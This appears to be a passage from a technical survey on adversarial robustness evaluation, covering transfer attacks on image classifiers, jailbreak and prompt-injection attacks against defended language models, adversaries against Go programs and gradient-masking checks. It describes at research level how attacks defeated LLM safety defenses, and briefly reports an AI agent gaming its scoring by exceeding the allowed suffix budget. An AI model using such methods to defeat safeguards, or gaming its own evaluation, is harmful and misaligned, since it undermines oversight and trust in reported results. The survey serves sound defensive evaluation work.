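If adversarially trained models share weaknesses, each is a good surrogate for attacking the others. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on ImageNet. They trained 36 network designs with free adversarial training, which is related to PGD training but needs less computation. It reuses each batch several times and updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. For the transfer test, they chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

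The momentum integrated gradients attack adds up gradients over 20 copies of the picture, at brightness levels from nearly black to normal. This is meant to find the parts of the picture that matter most to the prediction, because other networks are more likely to use those parts too. The attack used a perturbation budget of 16/255 on 2,000 pictures. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight target models, and accuracy under attack is also averaged over the four surrogates.

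| Source of the examples | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Attacks transferred better from the adversarially trained version of a surrogate than from the ordinary version in all 32 pairings with adversarially trained targets and in 27 of 32 pairings with ordinary targets. The exceptions include pairs from the same family, such as a small and a large vision transformer, where the ordinary surrogate closely resembled the target.

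The test budget matters a great deal here because the transfer attack used 16/255, eight times the training budget of 2/255 given in an appendix. Awad and colleagues also measured white-box accuracy at budgets up to 5/255. Under twenty-step PGD, the eight adversarially trained targets average 36.4% accuracy at 2/255 and 10.1% at 5/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so it can average no more than about 10% at 16/255. The transfer attack left accuracy slightly higher, at 13.2%, even though its budget was over three times 5/255.

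The 13.2% accuracy is unsurprising, because these models had almost no robustness left at 16/255. It doesn't mean that robust surrogates defeat models within their training budget, or that they reveal weaknesses a direct attack would miss. But the budget can't explain the 35-point gap between the two kinds of surrogate, because both attacks used 16/255. Ordinary surrogates left accuracy at 48.1%, so they missed most of the adversarial examples that existed. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 8/255 for both training and testing, the gap was 22 points. Robust surrogates therefore have an advantage at the training budget too, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the wider gap at 16/255 to the larger budget.

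Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on the same meaningful features. In one example, the adversarially trained version of a network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded to feather texture and background patches. This example illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it. Transfer also depended on architecture. Attacks made using the adversarially trained small vision transformer left the seven convolutional targets, which are built from local filters, with 15–28% accuracy, while attacks made using the convolutional surrogates left them with 5–13%. Against the only vision transformer among the targets, the transformer surrogate's attacks were more effective.

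They also warn that as adversarial training spreads, each defended model gives attackers a better surrogate for the others. That is a reasonable concern for companies that rely on keeping their weights secret. It is less serious for a robustness claim that already assumes a white-box attacker, who can do at least as much damage as one using a surrogate.

### Black-box tests on RobustBench models

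Most transfer attacks were developed against undefended models and with large budgets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested them on ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 5,000 pictures and the usual budget of 4/255. An attack counted as successful if it changed the target's prediction. LGV, a transfer attack that trains the surrogate further to collect many variants of it, succeeded on 90.1% of pictures against an ordinary 50-layer network. Against an adversarially trained network of the same design, LGV succeeded on 2.9% and AutoAttack, which had access to the network's weights, succeeded on 43.8%.

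The 2.9% figure came from using an ordinary network as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust models on RobustBench, the success rate of an attack called GHOST rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES, which combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights using the target's outputs, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, still less than half of AutoAttack's rate of about 26%. Across all attacks and robust targets, success rates rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

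Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a strong defense against attackers who don't have the model's weights. The results support this for the tested attacks at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They also show that a success rate of only a few percent can be due as much to a mismatched surrogate as to a robust target.

Against an ordinary target, the robust surrogates lowered success rates by 35 points on average. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 table above but not with Awad and colleagues, whose adversarially trained surrogates were slightly better even against ordinary targets. The degree of robustness may explain the difference. Awad and colleagues' surrogates were trained at only 2/255, while Djilani and colleagues chose a surrogate from the models with the best defenses on RobustBench.

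*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) had already used slightly robust surrogates for targeted transfer attacks, which try to produce one chosen wrong label. According to Djilani and colleagues, it found that examples from non-robust networks don't transfer to adversarially trained ones. Its robust surrogate was an ordinary adversarially trained 50-layer network, which Djilani and colleagues consider only slightly robust by current standards. Slightly robust surrogates may therefore produce more general examples, while highly robust ones may produce examples that exploit weaknesses found only in other robust models. This remains a hypothesis, because no single experiment here varied the surrogate's robustness while holding the attack, budget and target fixed.

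Gradient measurements support the need to match robust targets with robust surrogates. Djilani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust networks had very different architectures.

One RobustBench model that Djilani and colleagues tested combines a robust network with an ordinary one to improve clean accuracy. AutoAttack succeeded against it less often than against any other model in their tests, but several transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates succeeded more often against it than against much older adversarially trained models. The researchers suspect that the transferred examples exploited its ordinary component. A model can therefore rank differently under transfer attacks than under AutoAttack because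 of how closely the surrogate resembles it.

### Undertrained surrogates and ensembles

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) made transfer attacks stronger by stopping the surrogate's training early. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks saved at every second epoch, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The best surrogates came from well before the end of training. Examples made with a momentum attack on a fully trained ResNet-18 left a second ResNet-18 with 15.63% accuracy, while examples from an earlier version of the surrogate left it with 2.23%. On GoogLeNet, which has a different design, accuracy fell from 26.64% to 5.62%. Gains on ImageNet were usually smaller, and one of the five surrogate designs hardly improved.

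They attribute the improvement to the earlier versions having gradients more like those of other networks and less curved loss surfaces, which made the attack less likely to stop at a peak that existed only in the surrogate. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the surrogate's design accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy.

Miller and Vosoughi argue that researchers had underestimated transfer attacks by treating a fully trained copy of the target as the worst case, as Mądry and colleagues did. Their results refute that assumption for ordinary targets, where stopping the surrogate's training early made attacks transfer better. Stopping early did not help between two robust ResNet-18 networks, though it did with FGSM-trained networks that had failed to become robust. A fully trained robust copy is still a sensible choice of surrogate for a truly robust target.

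An evaluator can also attack several surrogates at once, by looking for one change that raises their average loss:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta_j,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where θ₁ to θₘ are the weights of the *m* surrogates. A change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat the surrogates and the possible targets as samples from two distributions of models. They derived an upper bound on an attack's expected failure on the targets, which is its failure on the surrogates plus two penalties. One grows with how sharply the loss changes around the adversarial example, and the other with the difference between the two distributions. They therefore look for examples in flat regions of the loss and use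 surrogates that are vulnerable in different ways.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily reduce the second penalty. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked their three held-out networks together, the resulting examples were no stronger than those made on each network separately. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, BASES had a 1.26% success rate against Swin-L with ten ordinary surrogates of varied design, and 12.55% with adversarially trained ones. None of the ten ordinary surrogates had been adversarially trained, as the target had. An outside attacker has to guess how the target was trained, but an evaluator usually knows and can train a matching copy, so a weak result from mismatched public models is a poor substitute for this test.

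## The same tests on language models and Go programs

For image classifiers, ε limits how much an attacker may change an image, and every test described so far depends on it. Text and board games have no equivalent measure, so researchers who adversarially train language models and Go programs have had to choose other limits before running the same tests.

### Budgets for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't shift it by 8/255. The attacker's goal is different too. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a harmful answer that the model's developers trained it not to give. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads while working for another person, such as an email. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of requests or tasks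 on which the attack succeeds, so a low rate is good for the defense.

The simplest budget is the length of the text the attacker adds, often a suffix of *M* tokens after a harmful request. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) relates this length to the ℓ2 norm. If each token is a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, replacing one token changes two entries by 1, which is an ℓ2 distance of √2. Replacing *M* tokens gives a distance of √(2*M*), or about 6.3 for 20 tokens and 15.5 for 120.

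Search effort is another budget, and it limits text attacks far more than image attacks. The standard gradient-based method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose token replacements, tries many of them and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimize a 20-token suffix, or 256,000 queries for one prompt. PGD-10 needs ten gradient computations for one image.

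An attack can also alter the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels, and ε has its usual meaning again. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets ε to infinity and limits only the number of gradient steps. Altered embeddings rarely match real tokens, so someone who can only type text can't use them, but generating them as training examples takes little compute.

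Different attacks can be compared by how much computation they need. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured the computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate against adversarially trained spam classifiers. As the defender used more computation for training, the attacker also needed more, but the attacker's requirement grew more slowly than the defender's at every model size studied. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if models and training keep growing.

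None of these budgets requires the altered text to keep its meaning. Large changes to a picture can alter its correct label, but a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, as Hu and colleagues point out. A jailbreak defense therefore usually has to withstand any text, including long or strange prompts. The attack success rate alone can be misleading, because a model that refused every request would score zero. Evaluators therefore also check how often the model answers harmless requests.

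### Short training text and longer attacks

Fu and colleagues needed 12 to 14 hours to train a model on 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50 tokens, so they asked how well training on short suffixes protects a model against attacks with longer ones.

Their theory covers a much simpler model, a linear transformer with one layer. The model receives *N* solved examples of a regression problem, each with *d* input values, and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends *M* more examples and may move the inputs of each by a limited ℓ2 distance. If the model trained against *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ altered examples and faces *M*ₜₑₛₜ of them, its expected squared error is at most

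$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the attack's length. It stays constant if the training length grows with the square root of the test length, so training at length 10 would suffice to keep the term from growing against an attack of length 100, and training at 20 would do the same for one of 400. But against an attack of length 100, training at the full 100 makes the term 10,000 times smaller than training at 10 does. The result is an upper bound, so the actual errors could be much closer together.

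Fu and colleagues then trained five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with √*M*ₜₑₛₜ/*M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ, and the correlation was above 0.7 for every model. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

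These results support training on short suffixes better than they support the square-root relationship. The training length varied tenfold, while the square root of the attack length varied only about fivefold. The correlation could still be high if longer training suffixes helped and the attack length hardly mattered. Robustness also declines more slowly here than for the image classifiers, but the two declines are hard to compare. Going from 20 to 120 tokens multiplies the ℓ2 distance by only about 2.4, and a 120-token attack has a larger space to search.

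The pattern weakened with attacks that training hadn't used. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some of the models, and for GCQ on Llama-3-8B it was zero. Two more suffix attacks almost never succeeded after training, leaving little to correlate. Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't add a suffix. The table shows how often these two attacks succeeded at each training suffix length.

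| Attack | Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Training on GCG suffixes helped against PAIR, but lengthening the training suffixes from 5 to 50 tokens did not help further. Increasing the training budget therefore improved protection against only some kinds of attack.

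### Algorithms that training did not use

An early model named R2D2 had already shown this limit. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, introduced it to demonstrate adversarial training with GCG. Running GCG from scratch took 20 minutes per prompt, too long to repeat for every batch, so the trainers kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, they improved eight of these with five GCG steps against the current model, then trained the model to refuse them.

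GCG succeeded against R2D2 on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models at the time. R2D2 also resisted every other attack in the benchmark better than a comparable model without the training, though the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. Later that year, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adapted an attack to R2D2 in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* and succeeded on all 50 requests they tried. The best earlier attack had reached 61%, on a different set of requests. The adapted attack used the model's output probabilities but no gradients. With an image classifier, that would suggest gradient masking, but the researchers also changed the wording around the request, so the cause is unclear.

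More recent methods mostly train on altered embeddings, as continuous adversarial training (CAT) does. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead alters the model's internal activations. *MixAT* (2025) combines altered embeddings with requests that another model has reworded persuasively. It seemed to generalize well. The BEAST attack, which wasn't used in MixAT's training, never succeeded against two MixAT models, but it succeeded 87.5% of the time against one of the same models without MixAT training.

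Hu and colleagues then tested such models with an attack called inpainting, which uses a diffusion language model to generate natural prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position. The table gives attack success rates against versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 requests. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request. The last column gives the share of requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded.

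| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

An evaluator who ran only GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N would have found all three established methods, CAT, LAT and MixAT, highly robust. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the small, fixed set of prompts that the training problem averages over, because most ways to ask for something harmful are far from all of these prompts. Existing methods handle the other part of the problem, the inner maximum, reasonably well. It searches near each training prompt for the worst change.

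The paper's own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to prompts generated by inpainting. Its 32% is therefore a result on the attack used in training, and a new algorithm might succeed against DAT as inpainting did against CAT. This is a real concern because the model trained on inpainting prompts alone resisted inpainting but failed against Best-of-N on 88% of requests. The defenses also made the model more cautious. In a test of needless refusals, the undefended model complied with 66% of requests, while the versions trained with CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT complied with 44% to 46%.

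*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much better generalization for a defense that adjusts a few of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The defense rejected an average of 97.2% of attacks when trained only on GCG prompts and 98.3% when trained only on jailbreaks written by people. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4%, almost the same as when trained on all three kinds of prompt. It evidently didn't need adversarial examples to resist these attacks, so its scores are poor evidence that learning one attack protects against another. The scores also don't measure how well it would resist an attack optimized to defeat it.

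### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues ran that kind of test on twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. One method used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model, rewarding it when its prompts came closer to success. Another was an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes to the best prompts so far. They also used gradient-based attacks and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

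Three of the defenses trained a model on existing attacks. Against Meta SecAlign, a prompt-injection defense, the fixed attacks in a benchmark for AI agents succeeded 2% of the time, and the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. The reinforcement learning attack had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, on HarmBench's requests. Against StruQ, another prompt-injection defense, the same attack made the model produce a chosen phrase in every case tested.

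Nasr and colleagues gave all these attacks ample computation because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be beaten, not how much computation that would take. A defense that falls only to a computationally intensive attack may still deter casual attackers. They reply that a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is no real obstacle, and that security research normally assumes a well-equipped opponent.

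They compare the three failures to what happened with images. They argue that training on a fixed set of precomputed or weak attacks doesn't generalize. The only adversarial training known to produce meaningful robustness optimizes new attacks inside the training loop, and even that robustness covers only the space of attacks used in training.

*MixAT* supports part of this argument. On one model, replacing the attacks generated during training with ones prepared in advance raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 15% to 25%. But optimizing attacks during training has not been enough for language models. R2D2, CAT, LAT and MixAT were all trained this way. R2D2 failed on every request under an adapted attack, and the other three failed on 77% to 94% under inpainting. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses, including Data Sentinel, whose detector was fine-tuned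 with a min-max objective against adaptive attacks. Their reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time.

The qualification about the space of attacks therefore matters more than the distinction itself. On CIFAR-10, PGD training thoroughly searches a small, well-defined region around each picture. A language model's attacker can use any text, and training explores very little of it. On average, each prompt in R2D2's pool received only about 110 GCG steps over the training run, compared with 500 in a normal attack on a fixed model, and the trainers periodically reset a fifth of the pool. An attack run inside the training loop can still be weak, as FGSM is. The evidence points to a different gap in the embedding methods, which resist GCG well but fail on natural prompts far from those used in training.

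### Attacks developed on other models

An attacker can use surrogates to develop attack algorithms as well as individual adversarial examples. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms without human help. Each agent started with code for more than 30 published methods. It repeatedly proposed a variant, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next. The surrogates were three undefended models, and the harmless task was to find a short text that makes the model output a randomly chosen sequence of tokens.

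The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which had been trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method with automatically tuned settings. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two leading agents' algorithms had success rates of 92% and 84%.

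The algorithms were developed on the surrogates, but each attack text was optimized directly against Meta SecAlign with full access to its weights. The experiment is therefore a test of different algorithms rather than a transfer attack in the usual sense. It shows that an algorithm can be effective without being designed around its target, and that 82% was too low an estimate of Meta SecAlign's vulnerability. It does not measure how well an attacker without the weights would do.

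The agents mostly recombined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. The leading agent did far worse when it started with GCG alone, without the other published methods. *Claudini* argues that new defenses should at minimum withstand such automated attacks. That would catch many weak defenses with little effort, but the agents need supervision. In a run against a different model, one agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted budget. Its training score improved, but its results on held-out targets did not.

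Attackers who lack a model's weights can craft prompts on another model, but how often those prompts transfer depends on how they were made. Hu and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-3-8B and tested the prompts on five other models, including one trained with LAT and one with Circuit Breakers. Inpainting prompts transferred much more often than those from GCG or Best-of-N, apparently because they exploit regularities in language that all the models have learned.

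In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built a defense specifically against transferred attacks. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same harmful prompts in their internal representations. Within a family of related models, GCG attacks transferred more successfully between models with more similar representations (a rank correlation of 0.91). AnchorRep therefore trains a small add-on that pushes the defended model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. It uses 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial examples, so it is not adversarial training. Between families, however, the correlation was negative (−0.34), which weakens the case that similar representations explain transfer.

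On the defense's intended test, at most 1.1% of 2,000 GCG prompts, nearly all made on other models, succeeded against any of five defended models. Before the defense, 36% had succeeded against Mistral-7B. But GCG transferred poorly in Hu and colleagues' comparison, so an attack that transfers better could succeed more often.

Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five attacks directly on the defended models, with 100 prompts each. The table gives the change in success rate due to the defense, in percentage points.

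| Defended model | GCG | PGD on embeddings | PAIR | AutoDAN | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | −28 | −50 | −4 | −8 |
| Mistral-7B | −36 | −42 | −10 | −74 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | −32 | −6 | −14 | −38 | −14 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | −32 | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Phi-3-14B | −12 | −8 | −10 | −12 | 0 |

The defense lowered the attack success rate in 21 of 25 cases and never raised it, though four of the reductions were four prompts or fewer. PGD on embeddings still succeeded on 40% to 88% of prompts against the two largest models, but an attacker limited to text couldn't use it. Such an attacker could use TAP, which rewords the request in ordinary language. TAP still succeeded on 42% of prompts against the defended Llama-3-8B, which had withstood 98.9% of transferred prompts.

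These direct attacks were standard methods applied to the defended weights, and none was designed specifically for AnchorRep. The success rates also depend on judgment. Defended models often gave fluent answers with no usable content, and Wertheizer and colleagues checked every apparent success against the defended models by hand and removed such cases. If they checked the undefended models less strictly, the comparison favors the defense.

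### New adversaries against hardened Go programs

Go avoids several of these complications. The rules limit the attacker to legal moves, and the final score shows who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. The strongest programs play far better than people, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an adversary, a program trained only to beat one opponent, that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the leading open-source program. This "cyclic" adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured the ring. The adversary played poorly in general and lost to human amateurs.

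Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three defenses would stop such attacks. Their adversaries could query the defended program's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. Instead of ε, they reported the adversary's training compute as a fraction of the defended program's. They also varied the number of visits, which are the positions the defended program examines before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

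KataGo's developer had already tried one defense, which was to start a small share of training games from hand-made positions containing cyclic groups. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For another defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. They also built a program on a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to check whether the network's design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

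| Hardened program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, continuing the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
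| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The non-cyclic adversary, which tricks the program into giving away two stones, needed 6% of the computation used to train its opponent. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5%, and the one that continued the series needed 26%.

Testing only against old adversaries would have made both programs look robust. After nine rounds, the hardened program beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. The vision transformer, at 512 visits, lost just 2.5% of games to the original cyclic adversary, which had trained against a convolutional program. After further training against the transformer, a version of that adversary won 78% of games, even when the program searched 128 times as many positions. An evaluator who tested the transformer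 only against the original adversary could have concluded that changing the network had nearly solved the problem.

Adversarial training made the attacks harder. The separately trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the hardened program at 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the unhardened program at the same number of visits. But the 4% partly reflects that adversary's limits, because the adversary that continued the series won 42% against the same hardened program even at 65,536 visits.

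Most of the successful adversaries still used cyclic groups but varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had learned to handle particular shapes rather than the general pattern. As with the language models, training worked well against some attacks but did badly against similar ones.

Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, because learning to beat any fixed adversary took little computation. Finding new adversaries took far more, 18 times as much as the defense in the nine-round experiment. The researchers suggest developing faster attacks to train against, or training methods in which a program faces a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself.

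## Reading the results together

The tests produce accuracy figures for each attack, budget and surrogate. Some combinations of figures would be impossible if every attack worked properly, so they reveal a faulty measurement. Others are normal for a model whose robustness is real but limited to the perturbations used in training.

### Patterns and their likely causes

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that masked gradients are misleading an attack:

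- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, even though 100,000 random points within the budget should turn up nothing that gradients miss.

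Each sign contradicts something that is true of a strong attack. For example, an attacker who has the weights can also run every attack that doesn't need them.

In the table below, the rows on transfer, one-step attacks and stalled success come from this list. The other two rows concern how far a model's robustness extends.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
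| Transfer or gradient-free attacks beat white-box ones | The model's gradients mislead the white-box attack | The white-box attack has poor settings, or stopped at a local maximum on a few inputs | Compare the attacks input by input, then rerun the white-box attack with a margin loss and more steps |
| One-step attacks beat many-step ones | The many-step attack gets stuck near its starting point | Its steps are too short or too few, or the examples come from a surrogate, where one-step examples can transfer better | Plot the loss at every step and keep the best point |
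| Success stalls below 100% as ε grows | The attack can't leave a flat or distorted region of the loss | The number of steps didn't grow with the budget | Add steps, change the loss, or start from a picture of another class |
| Accuracy collapses just beyond the training budget | The model learned to resist changes of that size and little more | The task is harder at that budget, or the larger change alters the correct label | Train a comparison model at the larger budget and look at the altered pictures |
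| Only a new distortion type succeeds | Training covered only one kind of change | The new attack has a more generous budget | Match the budgets, and check whether any successful change also fits the original one |

If a model's accuracy collapses beyond its training budget, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network just past 0.3, that doesn't make the original score wrong. The 13% accuracy in *Defense That Attacks*, which came from a transfer attack with eight times the training budget, doesn't make the original score wrong either.

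Signs of masking can also appear in models that have no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in two-class ballot classifiers. Some models were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and APGD's success against another didn't rise steadily with the budget. The researchers overcame the problem with a modified DLR loss. The standard version divides by a difference that includes the third-highest logit, which a two-class model doesn't have.

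Another quick check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked models that compress images to remove adversarial changes. PGD with 400 steps and a large budget defeated all of them except Hyperprior. Against Hyperprior, following random noise worked about as well as following the gradient, so the gradient was of little use to the attack.

### An invented model under all three tests

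The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD-10 examples at 8/255 with a new loss term, classifies 840 of 1,000 clean test images correctly. Under PGD-10 with steps of 2/255, it still classifies 580 of the 1,000 correctly, so its designers report 58.0% robust accuracy. An ordinary PGD-trained network scores 48.5% on the same test.

An evaluator first raises the budget while keeping the same ten steps. Accuracy is 41% at 16/255 and 35% at both 64/255 and 128/255. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture gray, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can exceed 10%. The small number of steps may explain the excess, because ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 20/255. When the evaluator uses 200 steps instead, accuracy falls to 14% at 128/255, which is still above that limit, and to 54.5% at 8/255.

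The evaluator then runs transfer attacks at 8/255. Examples made on an undefended network don't fool the model on any image where PGD had failed. Examples made on an ordinary PGD-trained network leave the model with 61% accuracy, so they are weaker overall than the white-box attack, and there is no sign of gradient masking in the total accuracies. But they fool the model on 45 images where 200-step PGD failed. That is far too many to attribute to PGD occasionally getting stuck in a local maximum, so the evaluator also tries a different attack algorithm.

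| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy under this attack alone | Pictures that no attack so far has fooled | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.0% | 580 | 58.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 54.5% | 545 | 54.5% |
| Transfer from an undefended network | 81.0% | 545 | 54.5% |
| Transfer from a PGD-trained network | 61.0% | 500 | 50.0% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 45.5% | 450 | 45.0% |
| Square Attack | 53.0% | 446 | 44.6% |

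Finally, the evaluator repeats the tests at larger budgets with targeted DLR. Accuracy is 19% at 16/255, 2% at 32/255 and zero at 128/255, so the attack no longer stalls. The ordinary PGD-trained network scores 44.3% after the same series of attacks, and the lead of the network trained with the new loss term has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 0.3.

PGD still found most of this model's adversarial examples, so the model's gradients were only partly misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that researchers should treat gradient masking as a matter of degree, and proposes metrics for comparing networks that take little compute to calculate.

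The gap between real models can shrink in the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds several published modules to the same adversarially trained 18-layer network. Without a module, the network scores 49.12% under PGD-20 and 44.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Two older modules, CAS and CIFS, raise the PGD-20 score to 50.02% and 51.30% but lower the AutoAttack score to 43.40% and 43.65%. The paper's own module beats the plain network by 9.5 points under PGD-20, 4.1 under a margin-based attack and 3.0 under AutoAttack, so it still helps under AutoAttack, but only about a third as much as under PGD-20.

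### The binarization test

Comparing attacks can't reveal a weakness they all share. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed running an attack on a modified model that is certain to have adversarial examples. If the attack can't find them, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness.

Their binarization test builds a separate two-class problem around each clean picture *x*. It draws random points of two kinds:

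$$d(\hat{x}, x) < \xi\varepsilon \;\text{ (inner points)}, \qquad d(\hat{x}, x) = \varepsilon \;\text{ (boundary points)}$$

*d* is the distance under the chosen norm, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that leaves a gap between the two groups. The evaluator passes all the points through every layer of the defended network except the last, then trains a new last layer to separate inner points from boundary points. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every boundary point is an adversarial example for *x* within the budget. Otherwise, the evaluator skips that image. The rest of the network stays the same, including anything in it that distorts gradients, and the evaluator rescales the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's.

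The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified model. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or easier by adding boundary points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds.

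They applied the test to thirteen published defenses with faulty original evaluations, and eleven of those evaluations failed. For one defense, the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test because a mistake in the evaluation code let the network's normalization layers keep changing during the attack. Holding those layers fixed and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

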